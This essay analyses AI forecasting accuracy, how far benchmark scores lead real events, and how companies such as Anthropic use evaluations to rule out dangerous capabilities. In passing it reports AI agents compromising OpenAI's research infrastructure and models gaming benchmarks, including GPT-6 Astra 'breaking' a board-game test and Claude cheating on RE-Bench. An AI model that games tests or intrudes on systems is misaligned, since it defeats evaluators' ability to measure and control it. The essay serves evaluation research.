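Cotra says she started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate only a little because she wasn't sure the faster recent pace was real. Her estimate of 24 hours is near the slow end of the table, and the projected 85 hours is near the fast end. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. The spring 2026 panel was even more cautious. Its forecast that horizons would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months. A doubling time of 131 days would give 5.8 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of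 6.

So a forecaster who had extended the most recent trend would have beaten nearly all these people on time horizons. Cotra's forecast for the ECI in effect did this, adding a year's growth of 15.5 points to 154 to get about 169. The record reached 174 in November, so extending the trend again gave too low a forecast, but only by about four months of progress.

The same approach can fail badly after a sudden jump. In May 2025, the person who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% easily by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He attributes his mistake to reading too much into o3's jump from 2%. Many people who forecast SWE-Bench Verified also expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, but they reached only 81%. Extrapolating the recent trend has worked best since then because progress stayed fast. If progress had slowed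 in 2026, the cautious forecasts would now look better, and I don't see how anyone could have ruled out a slowdown in advance from the scores alone.

### How little independent evidence there is

Most of these errors have a common cause, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and didn't slow down again. Counting each missed benchmark as separate evidence of bias exaggerates how much we know. If *n* questions have errors that are equally variable, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of

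*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7. The real correlation is unknown, but even dozens of benchmark questions about the same year may amount to only a few separate tests of forecasting skill.

People also tend to ask forecasters about things that somebody already measures, so we know most about accuracy on the questions that were easiest to forecast. A survey can include FrontierMath because Epoch AI publishes scores, but there was no comparable series for how well AI chooses research questions, for example. Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on questions about real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

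Tests can change between the forecast and the result. A major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. The comparison is hardest for FrontierMath, because errors in its original problems would have made a score of 94% practically impossible. That score must come from the corrected version, whereas Todd forecast 32% on the original, which had a much lower ceiling. His forecast was still far too low, since scores on the original version had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

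Other forecasts became impossible to score. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the survey's question about it has no answer. METR's old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they couldn't test most of Cotra's forecast range. She had predicted that her 80th percentile would be too long for METR to measure precisely. When a test saturates, forecasts of fast progress are the hardest to confirm, which could make forecasters who predicted slower progress look more accurate than they were.

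Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is also a poor guide to whose longer-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later.

### How much warning the forecasts gave

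The table compares the time each forecast implied people had with the time they actually had. The times for revenue and the 24-hour horizon are interpolated from the figures above. The time for the maths problem ends in the month OpenAI published its solution, and the time for two-week tasks assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Months expected | Months in reality |
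|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open maths problem | about 350 | 21 |
| AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath | 12 | about 12 |
| AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | $16bn of revenue | 12 | about 7 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath | 16 | 4 at most |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Time horizon of two weeks | 28 | about 16 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours | 11.5 | about 5 |
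| General public, April 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours | 8 | less than 1 |

Anyone who treated these dates as deadlines would have been ready on time in only one case. A company that needed six months to tighten its security before models reached a 24-hour horizon could have read Cotra's forecast in January and planned to start in June, but models had already reached that horizon by then. Even if the company had started the day she published, it would have finished about a month late.

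Planning for the fast end of a forecaster's range would have helped, but not enough. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that models would reach 40 hours or more by December, and they did so in September. Her revised forecast was more useful because she published it in early March, about three months before models passed 24 hours by the same estimate. A company that followed her updates and could respond in ten weeks would have had enough time.

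## Do benchmark scores move before real events and real work do?

The forecasters in these surveys were mostly predicting test results. A hospital or a regulator needs to know how long after a test result the number of attacks, the way people work, or something else outside the test changes. By late 2026, enough had happened in three fields to date both the test results and the changes outside the test.

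| Field | Earlier test result | Event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 82% on Cybench, end of 2025 | Marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, from September 2026 | about 8 months |
| Mathematics | 41% on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI disproves a well-known conjecture, May 2026 | about 5 months |
| AI research | Time horizon of just over 2 hours, August 2025 | OpenAI's agents finish about half of its 2-to-4-hour research tasks alone, October 2026 | about 14 months |

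The scores moved first in all three cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because it's easy to find a warning after the event. If a regulator had decided in 2024 to act whenever the leading test in a field reached 50%, Cybench would have triggered action during 2025, at least eight months before the attacks. FrontierMath passed 50% sometime in 2026, which would have given less than five months' notice, or possibly none.

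### Hacking tests and the attacks of autumn 2026

The Cybench record rose from 45% to 82% during 2025. Other measures still had room to rise when the attacks came. Mantell and Stewart report scores on the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and October's leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

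In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks in response to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI wrote in August that results on cybersecurity benchmarks had arguably been cause for alarm even before this.

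Attacks by people using AI rose later. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had therefore risen at least sevenfold. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

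However, an Epoch AI analysis that Stewart listed in early October found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Both findings could be correct if the rise had only just begun when Epoch AI collected its data. Incident counts may also lag behind attacks, because victims have to notice a breach before they can report it.

The delay between the Cybench score and the attacks may have been due more to price and access than to ability. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored 160 on the Cyber ECI in October, about what closed models had scored six or seven months earlier. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost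 of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, work that cost $100 in March would have cost about $28 in September.

Defenders could use the rough rule that when a closed model first reaches a worrying score, attackers may have the same ability cheaply about half a year later. One case is thin support for this rule, though. AI companies can react much faster than half a year. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%.

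### One success is enough for a discovery

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

The FrontierMath record rose from about 24% around the end of 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. Because of the errors in the test, a score of 41% was about 60% of the attainable marks. Epoch AI did not announce those errors until May, the same month as the proof.

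The hardest FrontierMath problems, which are the closest to real research, gave an even weaker signal. Ten months before the proof, the best model had solved three of the 48 problems in Tier 4. But an average score is a poor guide to this kind of event, because a discovery takes only one success. If a model attempts *n* open problems and has an independent chance *p* of solving each, its chance of solving at least one is

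1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each of 500 problems has a 39% chance of solving at least one. A model with a 1% chance on each has a 99% chance. Either model would most likely score zero on a 48-problem test of the same difficulty. Scores on a test as hard as the problems themselves can therefore stay at zero until after the first discovery, so an easier test gives better warning.

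Scores on FrontierMath's lower tiers rose in 2025, some months before AI's first notable result in mathematics. By September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, the record on the corrected version had reached 94%, so the test had little left to measure. Epoch AI observed in August that mathematicians seemed to regard AI's insights so far as the sort that people regularly have. Scores on problems with known answers give little idea of when AI will have insights that people rarely have.

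Attackers have the same advantage as mathematicians, since they can try thousands of systems and may need only one to be vulnerable. But most employers can't use an assistant that gets only one task in a hundred right, so models can do well on a test long before they are useful for real work.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has published figures on how AI agents perform in its own research. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, updated the method and used newer data. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

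| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-to-4-hour tasks completed without human intervention | 23% | 46% |
| 4-to-8-hour tasks completed without human intervention | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the first two. They come from drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates, placing each rate at the geometric midpoint of its band. The 80% horizons are less certain because they are far shorter than any task in either band.

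The October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes is close to what METR first measured for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By this measure, the benchmark reached this level about 14 months before real work at OpenAI did. RE-Bench scores also rose early. At the end of 2025, the record on its AI research tasks was 1.13, well above the 0.66 that the median human expert reached in eight hours. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish most 4-to-8-hour tasks alone.

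OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show how much the agents improved. Such a change could have a large effect because success varies so much between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs models for users. If these were the only two kinds of job and monitoring grew from a quarter of the total to half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

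Monitoring grew noticeably between January and August, according to OpenAI's September report. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear, though only a very large shift in the mix of tasks would double the success rate within a single band.

Agents can be useful long before they are reliable. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, and has to do the whole task anyway if the agent fails. Delegating wastes time on average if the agent's success rate is below about 17%. At 23%, it saves an average of 11 minutes, and at 46% it saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. Researchers may therefore start using agents suddenly even if the success rate rises steadily.

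Agent use at OpenAI has risen quickly. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at public prices in October, up 62% from September, although a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

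This doesn't mean the agents could run the research alone. Over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks they completed successfully in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they wrote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

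InnovationEval, which Epoch AI introduced in October, tests whether AI can automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. These results give far less reason than RE-Bench does to expect that AI will soon choose and carry out its own research projects.

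### Faster code without clearly faster research

Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can do much of the work in AI research without significantly speeding up the whole process. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

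Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The project then takes 76% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3. If coding took no time at all, the factor would be just over 1.4. The rest of the time goes to things that a coding benchmark doesn't measure, like waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

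The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the weeks between the October report and the interview, but a company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The report is better evidence because it relies on measurements.

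Progress may also differ between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regards METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled as confirming something obvious, but a doubling is not obvious from Google DeepMind's data.

### Naam's factor of 33

Naam got his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by converting a model's ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to measure, then dividing that by the length of real tasks the company's agents complete 80% of the time. With horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario instead, the ratios were 111 and 114.

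Naam also estimates that the best models' inferred horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the real horizon at Google. The real horizons would therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16 minutes in the table above comes from a much cruder calculation but is close to the OpenAI figure.

The inferred horizons are less certain. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months after that, the record on 1 September would have been about six and a half hours, a quarter of Naam's 26.7 hours, so the ratio of 133 looks about four times too high. The ratio of 33 is more plausible because it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, close to METR's trend.

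One of the three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. This objection matters for the larger ratios, but the measured trend from May leads to a similar gap without using the ECI.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, and Naam criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. On the general ECI, though, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level in October, and Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind. If Anthropic's agents were still far better at real research, the benchmarks would have failed to show another important difference.

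The most serious objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that nobody could do with the information given, or start a task and then change the plan. Suppose 15% of tasks are like that. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, as in the earlier METR example, this makes the 80% horizon four times shorter but shortens the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

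The gap is still very large at 50%. METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. Even if METR's horizons were too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the benchmark horizon would be about eight times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's data.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends heavily on the choice of success rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In the table, it rose by only three minutes between March and October. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months. OpenAI's agents apparently became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The same pattern would appear if some of the tasks were impossible.

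Naam also criticises the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, but their November update no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Evidence that horizons overstate real performance weakens the older forecasts and the assumption that a 40-hour horizon means AI can do a week of somebody's job. It doesn't refute a forecast that starts from the measured speed of research.

### Why scores run ahead of work

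Benchmark designers and AI companies both favour tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam argues that this tends to leave out the messiness of real work. As a result, Newsroom America explains, AI progresses quickly in coding and mathematics but more slowly where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. The models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks are consistent with this.

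Marking can't be the whole explanation. At OpenAI, agents completed only 25% of jobs involving the code that runs models for users, even though a computer can check a good deal about that code, such as whether it works and how fast it is. Perhaps agents struggled because such code has to fit into a large system whose requirements nobody has fully written down. Employees learn much of what they need to know from colleagues and past mistakes, whereas a benchmark task normally includes everything needed to solve it.

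Access to a company's internal systems can narrow this gap. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams have noticed falling attendance at the sessions they held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This is a visible change in real work, even though a public benchmark can't test troubleshooting on one company's private systems.

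Contamination can also inflate a score. It happens when test questions or their answers leak into the material a model learns from. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction *f* of the questions and would otherwise score *s*, its measured score is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers, a true score of 50% becomes 60%, and a true score of 10% becomes 28%. On the curve from the earlier numerical example, the first error makes the model look about two months more advanced, and the second about seven months. Contamination therefore inflates low scores the most, and anyone who wants early warning has to use low scores.

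Two newer models did better on InnovationEval at reinventing the human training method, but they had already learned about it. Any test based on a recent discovery is useful only briefly, because models soon learn about the discovery.

Designers can check for contamination by repeating a test with fresh material. The game Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models were trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that difficulty, and top human players win about 95% of the time there, compared with 85% in the original. But a model that depended entirely on memorised advice should have done much worse in the sequel, so most of GPT-6 Astra's skill probably doesn't come from memorisation.

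Developers can also train a model for a particular test without seeing the answers. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" to mean prioritizing high scores over the abilities they are meant to measure. This is easier when a test has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the record horizon moved during 2025. Three more successes would have raised a model's score in that range by 21 percentage points. A developer that trained heavily on similar tasks could therefore raise its model's score a lot, even if it wasn't targeting METR's chart.

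Sometimes the model itself games the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra found what Stewart calls a "creative way to break" Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, much as Claude had cheated on RE-Bench. A tester who notices can fix the scoring, but scores from before the fix can't be compared with later ones.

The evidence suggests that gaming doesn't explain most of the gap. The advantage Ho and colleagues found on benchmarks that companies publicise was only about two and a half months of progress, a small part of a 14-month delay. Selecting clear, self-contained tasks probably matters more, since even honest designers who keep their questions private usually do it.

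### Giving AI the actual job

One way to avoid these problems is to test AI on work that somebody needs done. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks based on their colleagues' work at Epoch AI, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

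Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short on tasks that required broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which suggests they may be further behind in practice than their lag of six or seven months on the Cyber ECI implies. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short.

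The test is realistic, but 11 tasks are too few to measure progress precisely. A model with a 70% chance of doing acceptable work on each task would do all 11 acceptably only 2% of the time. If its chance rose to 80%, it would succeed on about one more task on average, a difference that could easily arise by luck. Epoch AI could detect a large improvement this way but would have trouble establishing a trend. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and a company with more routine work might find the same models good enough.

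The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It uses real projects from freelancing websites, and people compare what the AI delivers with what a human freelancer produced. Human grading allows the index to include work that no program could mark, but each new round takes more time and money than an automatic test.

Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Epoch AI expects to see more experiments of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of ordinary benchmarks. Such a case study has almost no lead time, because if the café prospers, AI can already do the work being tested. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. This is about what one would expect when agents finish fewer than half of OpenAI's longer research tasks on their own.

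## What could give an earlier signal, and what happens when a test can rule nothing out?

A café that prospers under an AI manager shows what AI can already do. Before releasing a model, AI companies also need evidence of what it can't do, because that determines how much protection it requires. Under its safety policy, a company typically names a dangerous ability and builds a test that any model with that ability should pass. It then treats a low score as an upper bound, a level of ability that the model has not reached. A high score leaves the company without an upper bound, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since the test is usually easier than the real task.

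Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1%. Now suppose that models have improved so much that 90% of those without the ability also pass. A pass then raises the chance from 20% to only 21%, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

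### Asking sixteen researchers

This happened to Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's policy reserved its stricter AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) protections for models that reached certain thresholds. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for AI research, and that these therefore no longer helped to rule out ASL-4 (quoted in *The Memo*, 2026). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model, with an experimental set-up, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

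So the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic researchers, who said the model did not meet the threshold. Staff estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Estimates that vary this much are an unreliable basis for an upper bound. A larger survey wouldn't fix this if colleagues who use the same model in the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

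Anthropic's risk report that month relied on an internal survey too. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including its internal research tests.

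Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could release the model under the existing ASL-3 protections, but thought the system for deciding this had broken down. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, predicted more generally in early 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities. With about half a year to go, models still score low on some 2026 tests. On InnovationEval, for example, two leading models came nowhere near matching a human-designed training method. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October, mostly because of AI, so low scores on a test of independent research evidently can't rule out a large acceleration. Chan may be right partly because old tests measure the wrong thing, even when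 models still fail them.

He also points out that better tests can't continue to provide reassurance if AI does become dangerous, because an accurate test would then detect the danger.

### Measuring the company instead of the model

Anthropic's later documents rely on other arguments. When Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic estimated how much faster its models were improving on its own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier pace. At those rates, the two months since Claude Opus 4.6 would equal between just under four and almost nine months of ordinary progress. Two months is a very short period for estimating a rate.

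Anthropic also reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

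In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded by comparison that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. That argument is reasonable for a weaker model, but any doubts about the stronger model carry over to the weaker one, and a company can't use the argument for its strongest model.

Since July, Anthropic's policy has had a threshold for the speed of research itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. With this threshold, the company no longer has to guess what a test score means for real research. But the measured speed rises only after AI has begun to accelerate the work, although Anthropic could act sooner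 if it expects the threshold to be crossed.

It has been hard to tell whether progress has reached that factor of 2. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less conclusive. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5 and a card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

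METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. The estimates are too uncertain to show exactly when progress passes 2, so a company that wants a warning would do better to act when 2 becomes plausible than to wait until it is the central estimate.

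### Six other sources of evidence

An ordinary benchmark costs little to run, but a low score on it is evidence about only one kind of task. The alternatives differ in how early they would give a signal, how much they cover and how much they cost.

| Method | When the signal comes | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | As models manage larger and larger programs | Precisely specified programming | Computing power for very long runs |
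| FrontierMath: Open Problems | When AI solves something new | Research mathematics | Mathematicians' ideas |
| EBR-bench | When models begin to learn from practice | One board game | Many long games |
| Controlled trials | Months after the models come out | Whatever work the trial includes | Participants' time |
| Tracking research tasks | As AI takes over parts of the work | All of AI research | Low for ratings, high for measurements |
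| Evaluators inside a company | While research is speeding up | One company's research | Experts' time and the company's consent |

### Programs of almost any size

In MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy of the original, which it can run any number of times to see what output each input produces. Its own version must behave identically. The original's outputs serve as the answer key, so nobody has to write one, and the designers can make the test harder by choosing a bigger program. Programs could range from about ten lines of code to tens of millions, as in the Linux kernel.

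Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI expected this to be very hard for AI, but models had solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. The hardest task they had definitely completed was a 16,000-line program that converts a simple text format into web pages. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks for it, though he calls this estimate extremely speculative. Models also made substantial progress on programs of about 100,000 lines, such as the one that runs Apple's programming language Pkl, but could not finish them.

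There is still a lot of room above that. If the size of program that models can rebuild doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, getting from 100,000 lines to 10 million would take about two years, which is about as long as GPQA Diamond lasted. Meanwhile, forecasters could watch the size increase step by step instead of waiting for a score to rise above zero.

The upper bound that a failure on MirrorCode puts on a model's ability depends on the budget, though. Models had up to about a billion tokens for each of the largest programs, and Adamczewski's best guess was that they would have succeeded with more. He was similarly unsure about an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI write a C compiler. Carlini stopped after spending about $20,000, and Adamczewski didn't know whether progress had stalled or Carlini didn't want to spend more.

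Epoch AI observes that longer thinking tends to bring logarithmic gains at best, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the spending. That might make many tasks too expensive for now, but perhaps not for long. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling by about 47% a quarter, a run that costs $20,000 today will cost about $1,600 in a year. A company that wants an upper bound to hold until its next model therefore has to test with much more computing power than users can afford today.

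MirrorCode's more basic weakness is that it specifies every detail of the task, so a model can always check how close its program is to the required behavior. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that learning to work without such feedback could take 18 months of progress. A perfect score would show that AI can build almost any software that somebody has described exactly, but it would show very little about whether AI can decide what to build.

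### Problems with no known answer

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program that checks proposed solutions. Because no answers are known yet, none can have leaked into the training data. A wrong answer key can't lower the highest achievable score either, although a faulty checking program could.

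Epoch AI selects problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea. It wants to find out whether AI can have ideas unlike those people regularly come up with. Any solution would at least give mathematicians something specific to examine. The set also can't saturate in the way an exam can, because solving every problem in it would produce new results in mathematics.

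We can learn very little from a score of zero on open problems, because a problem may be too hard for today's models, too hard for anyone, or impossible to solve in a form that the checking program accepts. Open problems also give no advance warning of AI making original discoveries, since the first solution would itself be such a discovery. They are better suited to recording when that happens.

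Once somebody publishes a solution to a problem, later models may learn it, so their success on that problem is also weaker evidence of ability. Testers could compare several models fairly by giving them a fresh batch of problems on the same day. If they also ran last year's models on each new batch, they could link the batches, much as Ho and colleagues link benchmarks. That would require a steady supply of suitable problems, which are hard to find.

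### Abilities that grow after the test

Safety testing before release relies on the assumption that a model's ability will stay roughly the same afterwards. Epoch AI points out that this assumption fails if a model can improve at a task by trying it repeatedly. The model would usually improve by keeping better notes on what it has learned, without any change to its parameters.

Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task, and each attempt raises its odds of success by 10%. Its success rate would be 29% after five attempts and 81% after thirty, so a company that tested it only five times would get a badly misleading upper bound on that rate.

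EBR-bench, the board-game test on which models have so far barely improved with practice, measures how much scores rise from one game to the next. Even a model that starts out playing badly could therefore give a signal by improving. That signal could come very early, because a model that learned well from practice might soon become good at many tasks it currently fails.

But EBR-bench is only one game. Models may be poor at learning its strategy and still get better with practice at breaking into computers, where they find out at once whether an attempt worked. A flat score on EBR-bench therefore gives some reassurance about general learning but hardly any about a particular dangerous skill. Evaluators could repeat the dangerous-capability tests themselves many times and let the model keep its notes, but this would multiply the cost of those tests. A rising score on EBR-bench could also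 come from learning to exploit the rules, since GPT-6 Astra found a way to break the benchmark.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

In a controlled trial, researchers decide at random who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. This comes much closer than a benchmark to measuring some of the risks that companies worry about, such as whether AI would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It also covers skills that nobody has turned into an automatic test, because participants use their own judgment and laboratory technique.

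Randomised trials produce results late. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, but the paper came out in February 2026, the month in which Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's research tests. Because of this delay, Chan doubts that trials can replace benchmarks in decisions about the newest models.

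A trial of that size can also miss a large effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" sets a weaker upper bound on the effect than it seems to. Suppose two groups of about 76 people each attempt a task that 10% can do without AI. AI would have to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A rise from 10% to 20% would double the number of people who could do something dangerous, but a trial would need nearly 400 participants in total to have the same chance of detecting it.

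METR has had a different difficulty with its trials of programmers, in which it randomly decides for each task whether the programmer may use AI. The first, in early 2025, found no significant gain in productivity. The trials became harder to run as AI improved, because some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks its later estimate, that AI multiplies productivity by 1.04 to 1.2, is too low as a result.

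### Sixty pieces of a researcher's job

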